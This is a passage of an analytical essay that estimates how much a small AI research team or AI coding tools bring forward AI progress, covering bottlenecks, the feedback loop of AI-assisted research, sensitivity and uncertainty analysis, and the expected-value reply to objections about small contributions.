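|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Every stage after writing the code needs human effort that AI has sped up less. Somebody has to read the new code, decide whether to accept it and prepare the release. A person who can review only ten changes a day can't keep up when an agent writes 28.

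Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work that arrives from one stage and the human effort at the next, so each is a poor replacement for the other. With that value, and with both inputs counting equally at the start, the output of a stage is

(0.5 × U^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where U is the work that arrives and H is human effort, both starting at one. Doubling U raises output by 21 per cent. Making U unlimited raises it by only 26 per cent, because by then human effort sets the pace.

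People may not use the extra software either. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen. They can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them.

The study is an imperfect guide to AI research because it leaves out most software that companies write for themselves and can judge quality only indirectly. Developers might also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, though adopters and their matches had followed similar trends beforehand, and tests with ordinary coding tools gave some reassurance. Still, if 17 times as much code can come with 30 per cent more releases, an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic could come with a small gain in research. At Anthropic, the equivalent of a release is an improvement that makes it into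 a frontier model, and getting from code to such an improvement also requires experiments on scarce chips and decisions about what to try.

### From faster engineering to faster AI progress

In a 2025 online essay, one forecaster guessed that AI able to complete eight-hour engineering tasks inside an AI company about half the time would be about as useful as making the company's research engineers twice as fast. Overall progress would speed up by less, because engineering is only part of research labour, research also needs compute, and better algorithms and software supply only about 55 per cent of AI progress. On assumptions the forecaster considered somewhat generous, doubling engineering speed would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, and quadrupling it would make progress about 1.5 times as fast.

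The values used here for the team of five give even smaller effects. Doubling all research labour would make algorithms improve 12 per cent faster and overall progress 5 per cent faster. Quadrupling it would make overall progress 11 per cent faster. The forecaster's figures imply that algorithmic progress responds to engineering with an elasticity of about 0.45, instead of the one sixth used here, partly because good engineers also make experiments cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.45, and with algorithms accounting for 55 per cent of progress, the modest tool would bring AI forward by 26 minutes and the generous one by 22 hours.

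One commenter mostly agreed with the estimate but thought that bottleneck arguments are usually overstated, because extra resources also make new kinds of project practical. The forecaster also gave a 15 per cent chance that these systems would more than double the pace of progress. About half of that probability came from the possibility that AI would do something other than ordinary research labour, such as generating large amounts of better training data.

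AI has since reached the level in question. The forecaster assumed that this level would correspond to a time horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks and expected it about 1.3 years after the essay, but the best models reached it by May 2026, several months early. Overall progress has not obviously doubled. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose about 14 per cent faster than its trend in the year to September 2026. That is close to the forecaster's central estimate of 1.15x for such systems, but the match may be luck, because the difference from the trend is small and most of the models released that year came from research done before AI was so capable.

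### How feedback slows erosion

AI systems that help with research create a feedback loop. A better training method leads to a more capable model, which makes researchers more productive, so they find the next method sooner. A small contribution can therefore keep speeding up progress after its author has stopped work.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop by its gain, the product of three quantities: the returns to research effort, r, which they put at one; the gain in research effort from one more point on the capabilities index; and the number of points gained per natural-log unit of effective compute, about 6.5. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the loop gain is above one, so one more point has to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to pass that threshold, adopting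 it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no advantage in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold one by the time of Claude Opus 4.8, 16 points later. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so

loop gain = 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

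The effect on a one-off contribution follows from the erosion equation given earlier, in which a lead of x in log efficiency shrinks at the rate β × g × x. With feedback, the same lead also raises research effort by 0.6 × x, which speeds up algorithmic progress by λ × 0.6 × x. The two effects pull in opposite directions, and because λ ÷ β = r = 1,

rate of change of x = −g × (β − λ × 0.6) × x = −β × g × (1 − loop gain) × x

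Erosion slows to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 times its original rate, so a half-life of 1.5 years becomes about 3.8 years. For a milestone three years after the team of five disbands, the speed-up is 21 minutes instead of 9.

(The 1.5 years came from an r of 1.2. Using 1.2 in the loop gain as well would raise it to 0.7 and the half-life to five years.)

Two simplifications make the formula somewhat overstate how long a lead lasts. It assumes that a more efficient method helps researchers immediately, but a developer first has to train a new model with it, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. It also assumes that efficiency keeps tripling each year. If AI's help comes on top of the usual growth in staff and chips, progress accelerates and each per cent of efficiency saves less time, so the speed-up shrinks faster than a half-life of 3.8 years implies.

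If the loop gain is above one, a small lead in efficiency grows by itself instead of shrinking. With a gain of 1.2 and the same rate of progress, the lead would double in under eight years. The time saved need not grow, because the whole field would be accelerating too. If staff and chips stayed fixed, the time saved would stay constant, as on Conjecture's exponential curve.

### How uncertain the 9 per cent is

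The 9 per cent estimate is based on a poll and two model scores. The poll was about Mythos Preview, but the 16-point difference in scores is measured up to Opus 4.8. The estimate also treats a gain in people's productivity as an equal gain in research effort, although Cunningham and colleagues point out that labour accounts for only part of research. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

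| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Loop gain | Half-life of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' calibration | 9% | 0.6 | 3.8 years |
| AI doubles researchers' output instead of quadrupling it | 4% | 0.3 | 2.1 years |
| Output quadruples, but labour is a third of research effort | 3% | 0.2 | 1.9 years |
| Returns to research effort are 2.1 instead of one | 9% | 1.2 | none: the lead grows |

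The last row assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year instead of 3x. This is enough to raise the loop gain above one without assuming a larger gain from AI tools.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the latest models. Respondents to METR's survey put their gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, which is about 3 per cent per point if the index rises by 14 points a year. But their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 implies that the gain per point will fall to less than 2 per cent. These are guesses, mostly by people outside the leading companies, who may underrate the next models.

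Newer evidence from inside Anthropic points to a larger effect. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted this work into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time. If AI did its share as well as people would, and people spread the time they saved evenly over the rest, output per person would rise by about a third. Spread over the points the index ordinarily gains in five months, that is roughly 5 per cent per point. This figure covers only labour, so the effect on research effort as a whole would be smaller. It also leaves out the time people spend supervising AI.

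Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The loop could also weaken after a burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs a model on its chips. If that code is 50 per cent efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. However, their calibration leaves out a slower loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips.

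Tadepalli uses long-run trends instead of surveys. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks that all need doing, and better AI can do a larger share of them and do more work with the same chips. If AI only did more work per chip, the tasks left to people would limit progress, and if it only took on more tasks, a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more of them. Each kind of improvement has its own return, and the smaller return serves as the loop gain.

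Tadepalli's central estimate of the return is 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, the smaller of the two returns had a median of 0.99 and a 95 per cent interval of 0.44 to 2.21. A one-off lead in efficiency would hardly erode at a return of 0.99, but would have a half-life of 2.7 years at 0.44. Progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence.

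Most of the explained uncertainty came from one input, the growth rate of efficiency. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

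## How far the answer moves with the assumptions

Tadepalli found which inputs mattered most by varying them all and seeing how much the result changed. We can do the same for the team of five. The table gives each factor a central value, a low value that makes the speed-up small, and a high value that makes it large.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier researchers in the field | 15,000 | 5,000 | 1,700 |
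| Quality of the team relative to the average | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Labour's share of research effort | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| Duplication parameter (λ) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Algorithms' share of progress | 31% | 42% | 71% |
| Part of the work that no replacement would have done | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Yearly growth in research effort | 3x | 2.5x | 2x |
| Loop gain | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Speed-up at the end of the team's year | 4 seconds | 11 minutes | 3.8 days |
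| Part of the lead left three years later | 52% | 58% | 100% |
| Speed-up for a milestone three years later | 2 seconds | 6 minutes | 3.8 days |

The central column multiplies out as

8.76 hours × 1 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.42 × 0.3 × 0.58 = 6.4 minutes

Most of the values come from estimates already described, but three need explaining. A team has a quality of 10 if it has one star and 1 per cent of researchers produce half of all progress, as in the earlier example. Labour's share falls to 0.1 if salaries are a fifth of spending and an extra dollar of chips is worth twice as much as an extra dollar of salaries. The 30 per cent for replaceability is close to the figure for the earlier case in which the five posts would have stayed empty for three months.

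### Which assumptions matter most

In the next table, one factor changes at a time and the others stay at their central values. All results are for the milestone three years later.

| Factor changed | Speed-up | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the team | 3 to 64 minutes | 20 |
| Replaceability | 2 to 21 minutes | 10 |
| Size of the field | 2 to 19 minutes | 9 |
| Labour's share of research effort | 2 to 10 minutes | 5 |
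| Loop gain | 4 to 11 minutes | 3 |
| Algorithms' share of progress | 5 to 11 minutes | 2.3 |
| Duplication (λ) | 4 to 7 minutes | 1.8 |
| Growth in research effort | 6 to 7 minutes | 1.3 |

The quantities that economists have worked hardest to estimate are among those that change the answer least. Quality and replaceability change it most, and they depend mostly on who is in the team and who else applied for the jobs. A team could therefore improve its estimate more by asking its manager about the other candidates than by reading another paper on returns to research.

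Duplication affects the speed-up less than the fourfold range of λ would suggest, because a higher λ also makes the lead shrink faster. Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 makes the speed-up after three years only 15 per cent larger.

The table leaves out the implausible option of counting all 300,000 AI researchers equally. That would give 6 seconds instead of 6 minutes and put the size of the field at the top of the ranking.

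Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, call this way of ranking perfunctory unless the model is linear, because it never tries two unusual values together. With ten factors, it leaves more than 99.75 per cent of the possible combinations unexplored. The objection is weaker here than usual because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, where each factor has the same effect whatever the others are. The exceptions are λ, growth in effort, the loop gain and the date of the milestone, which together determine how much of the lead survives.

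### How errors combine

The high estimate is about 160,000 times the low one, but this greatly exaggerates the uncertainty, because it would take eight extreme values in the same direction to reach either end. Some errors will normally cancel. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo* gives a formula for independent factors that are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve:

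ln(range of the product) = √( (ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + … )

Here each r is the ratio of a factor's 95th percentile to its 5th. If three factors each have a ratio of 100, the ratio for their product is about 2,900, rather than the million you would get by multiplying the three ratios.

If we read the low and high values for the team as 5th and 95th percentiles, the formula gives an interval from 51 seconds to 1.9 hours, with a median of 10 minutes. The top of the interval is about 130 times the bottom. The median is above the central estimate of 6 minutes mainly because the range for quality extends much further up than down. Quality contributes 38 per cent of the variance on the log scale, replaceability 22 per cent and the size of the field 20 per cent. The other five factors together contribute the remaining fifth, so knowing all five exactly would reduce the ratio only from 130 to about 80.

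Suppose, as a simpler example, that an estimate is the product of five independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction at one standard deviation. The logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of ln 3 = 1.10, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of √5 × 1.10 = 2.46. The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of e^2.46, or about 12, in either direction. This is less than the 243 that comes from multiplying the threes together, because independent errors partly cancel.

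### The typical case and the expected value

In the same example, the average result is about 20 times the median. For a lognormal quantity,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. With σ = 2.46, the exponent is 3.02 and the mean is 20 times the median. The reason is that errors on a log scale are lopsided in ordinary units. A factor that is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low can add 200 per cent but take away only 67 per cent.

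Two people could therefore agree on every input and still give very different answers. If the median were 6 minutes and the mean two hours, one could truthfully say that the team will probably bring AI forward by a few minutes, and the other that the expected speed-up is two hours. The speed-up would exceed the mean only 11 per cent of the time. A total uncertain by a factor of six would produce a fivefold gap between the mean and the median. Christiano and Habryka differ by as much over ChatGPT, although nothing suggests that their disagreement arose this way.

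The same problem arose earlier in the search for alien life. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of planets with life. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, drew a value for each factor at random from published estimates, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100.

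Sandberg and colleagues also give an artificial example that multiplies nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average of 0.1 gives a one-in-a-billion chance of intelligent life at each star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. When they let the factors vary, the average was still 100, but the galaxy was empty 21 per cent of the time because the product was often very small.

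The mean is the right figure for weighing an expected harm against an expected benefit, but it depends heavily on the part of the distribution we know least about. In the five-factor example, more than half of the mean comes from the highest one per cent of outcomes. Many of these outcomes are impossible for a team of researchers, since neither labour's share of effort nor the share of the work that no replacement would have done can exceed 100 per cent. A commenter on *Making better estimates with scarce information* suggests cutting the distribution off where it stops being believable.

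The ranges in the table are narrower than those in the example, so the gap between the mean and the median is smaller. For the team, the mean is about 30 minutes, three times the median.

A related error is to divide by the average of an uncertain number, which understates the expected result. According to *Making better estimates with scarce information*, the result is 39 per cent too low when the top of the divisor's 90 per cent range is ten times the bottom. The range for the size of the field is nearly as wide, so dividing by the average of the possible sizes would understate the expected speed-up by about a third.

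### When the factors move together

These figures all depend on the factors being independent. If every pair of factors in the five-factor example had a correlation of just 0.25, the product would be uncertain by a factor of 32 instead of 12, and the mean would be about 420 times the median.

Some of the team's factors are probably correlated; for example, an outstanding researcher is also harder to replace. Beliefs about AI research can push several numbers in the same direction. For this reason, *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a critique of rough calculations used to rank the world's problems, recommends varying the inputs by worldview instead of at random.

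Someone who thinks progress comes mainly from chips, and that most researchers are interchangeable, would choose the low values for labour's share, algorithms' share and replaceability, and get 28 seconds. Someone who thinks progress comes from rare talent would choose the high values for all three, and get 27 minutes for an ordinary team (quality 0.5) and nine hours for a team with a star. Both sets of beliefs are coherent, and an average of their answers would not represent either view.

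Correlation can also narrow the range. Someone who counts only 1,700 researchers in the field has presumably left out the weaker ones, so a star stands out less from the average of those who remain. This makes it hard to justify combining a field of 1,700 with a quality of 10, so the 3.8 days in the high column are even less likely than the formula for independent factors implies.

### Whether the team could delay AI

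Every factor in the table is positive, so the formula cannot produce a delay for any choice of values. This result is not based on evidence about research teams.

The team could delay AI if it took chips from people who would have used them better. If the laboratory gives it an average share of the field's chips for experiments, 0.1 per cent, and compute makes up two-thirds of research effort, everyone else's output falls by 0.067 per cent of the field's total. The team must therefore be at least two-thirds as productive as an average team to avoid delaying AI. Before adjusting for replaceability and erosion, it would delay AI by 74 minutes if it found nothing and by 18 minutes if it were half as productive as average.

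In the example with a few stars, though, an ordinary team produces half the average. If the chips would otherwise have gone to another ordinary team, the progress lost by taking them is only half as large, and the team brings AI forward by 18 minutes instead. So whether an ordinary team speeds AI up or slows it down can depend on how well its laboratory allocates chips. A well-run laboratory would take chips away from a team that kept finding nothing, so a single bad year is more likely to delay AI than a whole career is.

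How much a contribution speeds up AI is a separate question from whether the speed-up is good for the world, and people often confuse the two. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes the same confusion about voting. Some people claim that one vote makes no difference, and when challenged they argue instead that nobody knows which candidate is better. The second argument would also apply to a vote that was certain to decide the election. Likewise, doubts about whether earlier AI is bad are no reason to think that the speed-up is small.

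### Whether a small push changes anything

Another objection is that AI progress moves in steps. A company may start a large training run every few months, so a method that is ready six minutes earlier will almost always go into the same run. If so, the team's real effect might seem to be zero.

The usual reply is that steps change how the effect is distributed but not its average. If large runs start every 90 days, finishing a method 6.4 minutes earlier has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting it into an earlier run. When that happens, the milestone comes 90 days sooner, so the expected speedup is 90 days divided by 20,000, which is again about 6.4 minutes.

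Philosophers have debated this reply mostly through the example of buying chicken. One shopper's purchase hardly ever changes how many birds a farm raises, but it has a small chance of triggering a large order. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that the expected effect of one purchase need not equal the average effect. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. A customer who knows this can be nearly certain that buying one more shirt won't change how many Richard prints.

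Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) reply in *Counting Your Chickens* that the effects of single purchases have to add up to the effect of many. By one estimate, buying a million more chickens leads farms to raise about 760,000 more, so the expected effects of those purchases must average about 0.76 chickens each. A shopper who claims to have almost no expected effect therefore needs some reason to think that their purchase is less likely than others to trigger an order. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell calculate an expected effect of more than 0.08 chickens per chicken bought even in an invented case where a restaurant chain's orders had not changed for ten years.

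The same reasoning applies to researchers. If the work of the whole field moves the date of a milestone, its researchers' expected effects can't all be zero. To be in the same position as Richard's customer, the team would have to know that its own work falls well short of the next threshold while other people's does not. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* points out that such knowledge requires other people's behaviour to be very predictable. Demand for paper T-shirts may be that predictable, but AI research is less so, because AI companies double their staff in a year and postpone training runs at short notice.

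Hedden agrees in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that the expected-value reply sometimes fails, for instance in cases that involve infinities, but a speed-up of a few minutes is not such a case.

A more serious possibility is that a few large discoveries account for most progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the measured gain, in log units, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The pattern is similar in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), where an AI agent improved an image classifier by 27 percentage points and its first successful change produced four-fifths of the gain. That may only mean the starting design lacked something obvious, since the first repair to a poor design usually helps most.

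Suppose one of the field's 1,000 teams produces 72 per cent of the progress each year. With the other factors at their central values, that team brings AI forward by about three days and each of the other 999 by less than two minutes. The average is still 6.4 minutes.

### Whether the milestone is near or far

The speed-up also depends on how far away the milestone is. The table uses the central values for everything except the loop gain.

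| Time from the end of the team's year to the milestone | Loop gain 0.2 | Loop gain 0.6 | Loop gain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 minutes | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 3 years | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 10 years | 17 seconds | 1.8 minutes | 11 minutes |

The loop gain hardly matters for a milestone next year, but for one ten years away it changes the answer by a factor of almost 40, more than anything in the ranking does. Knowing the loop gain is therefore much more important for someone who expects advanced AI in the late 2030s than for someone who expects it in 2028.

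Forecasts of the date can change by years without much new evidence. The forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* moved their median date for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years when they rebuilt their model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the changes to the model shifted their views more than the new data did. For the team of five, moving the date four years later would cut the speed-up from 6 minutes to 3.

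The split between algorithms and compute depends on the model in a similar way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant two times that of ordinary Transformers. Both measurements are correct, so we couldn't determine which growth rate to use by collecting more data on these models.

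*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* warns that uncertainty about the model can be much larger than the uncertainty calculated within it. The interval of 51 seconds to 1.9 hours allows for errors in eight numbers but not for factors that nobody thought to include, which is a good reason not to take it too literally.

### Do the estimates add up?

Estimates for everyone in the field should roughly add up to the progress the field makes. The simple share method passes this test by definition.

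The more detailed method seems to fail because it leaves 77 days of a year's progress unexplained. Before adjusting for replaceability and erosion, one team brings AI forward by 37 minutes, and 1,000 teams together bring it forward by 26 days. In the same calculation, the chips used for experiments account for 51 days and growth in training compute for 211.

Duplication accounts for all 77 days. The 37 minutes are what the field would lose if one team left and everybody else stayed. With λ at 0.5, the others make up for half the missing work. If all 1,000 teams left and took their chips with them, nobody would remain to make up for the loss, and the field would lose all 154 days of algorithmic progress. The separate estimates for researchers and chips add up to exactly half of that. Net figures add up to even less, because each assumes that somebody else would have filled the posts.

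The check reveals a fault in the interval given earlier. Quality is measured relative to the average team, so it has to average one across the field, but a lognormal distribution from 0.5 to 10 has a mean of 3.4. That might suit a team with good reason to think it includes a star, but if every team used it, their estimates would add up to more than three times the field's actual progress. For a team with no particular reason to think it differs from the average, we have to divide the estimate by 3.4. The median falls to about 3 minutes and the mean to 9, with a range from 15 seconds to 33 minutes.

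Gross estimates for single techniques don't have to pass the test, as the earlier case of the theorist and the engineer showed. *Shapley values* (2019) describes a way to divide credit so that the shares always add up to the total. A person's Shapley value is the average of what they add over every order in which the contributors could have joined, so the theorist and the engineer would get five days each instead of ten.

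Five days is the better number for dividing credit afterward. But if the engineer is already committed and the theorist is deciding whether to join, the theorist's decision is worth ten days. Likewise, a researcher who holds the last missing piece of a technique should use the full gross figure, adjusted for replaceability, even though colleagues could truthfully claim the same days.

Another check is to compare an estimate with one obtained in a completely different way. Christiano's guess about extra researchers came to 2.6 hours for the team, about four times the 37 minutes. That is reasonable agreement given how uncertain both figures are.

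### Which decisions depend on the details

Some decisions are the same under all the assumptions in the table. Anyone who would turn down a research job only if it brought AI forward by a week or more can take the job, because even the high column gives less than four days. This doesn't apply to founding a company or building a tool that thousands of researchers use.

The answer depends more on particular assumptions when the limit is lower. If the limit is half an hour, only the team's quality can push the central estimate over it alone, since no other factor raises the estimate above 21 minutes. Any one of five factors can push it over a ten-minute limit, so the calculation is little help there.

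The size of the speed-up hardly matters to someone who multiplies it by the world's population. Even the 2 seconds in the low column come to 500 years of life, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether those years are better or worse if AI arrives sooner.

Comparisons between projects are more reliable than absolute figures, because the factors the projects share cancel out. For example, a tool that makes 1,000 frontier researchers one per cent more productive for a year adds twice as much labour as the team's own research. If both are equally replaceable, the tool speeds AI up twice as much, for any of the values of λ, labour's share or algorithms' share in the table, and whether the field has 1,700 researchers or 15,000.
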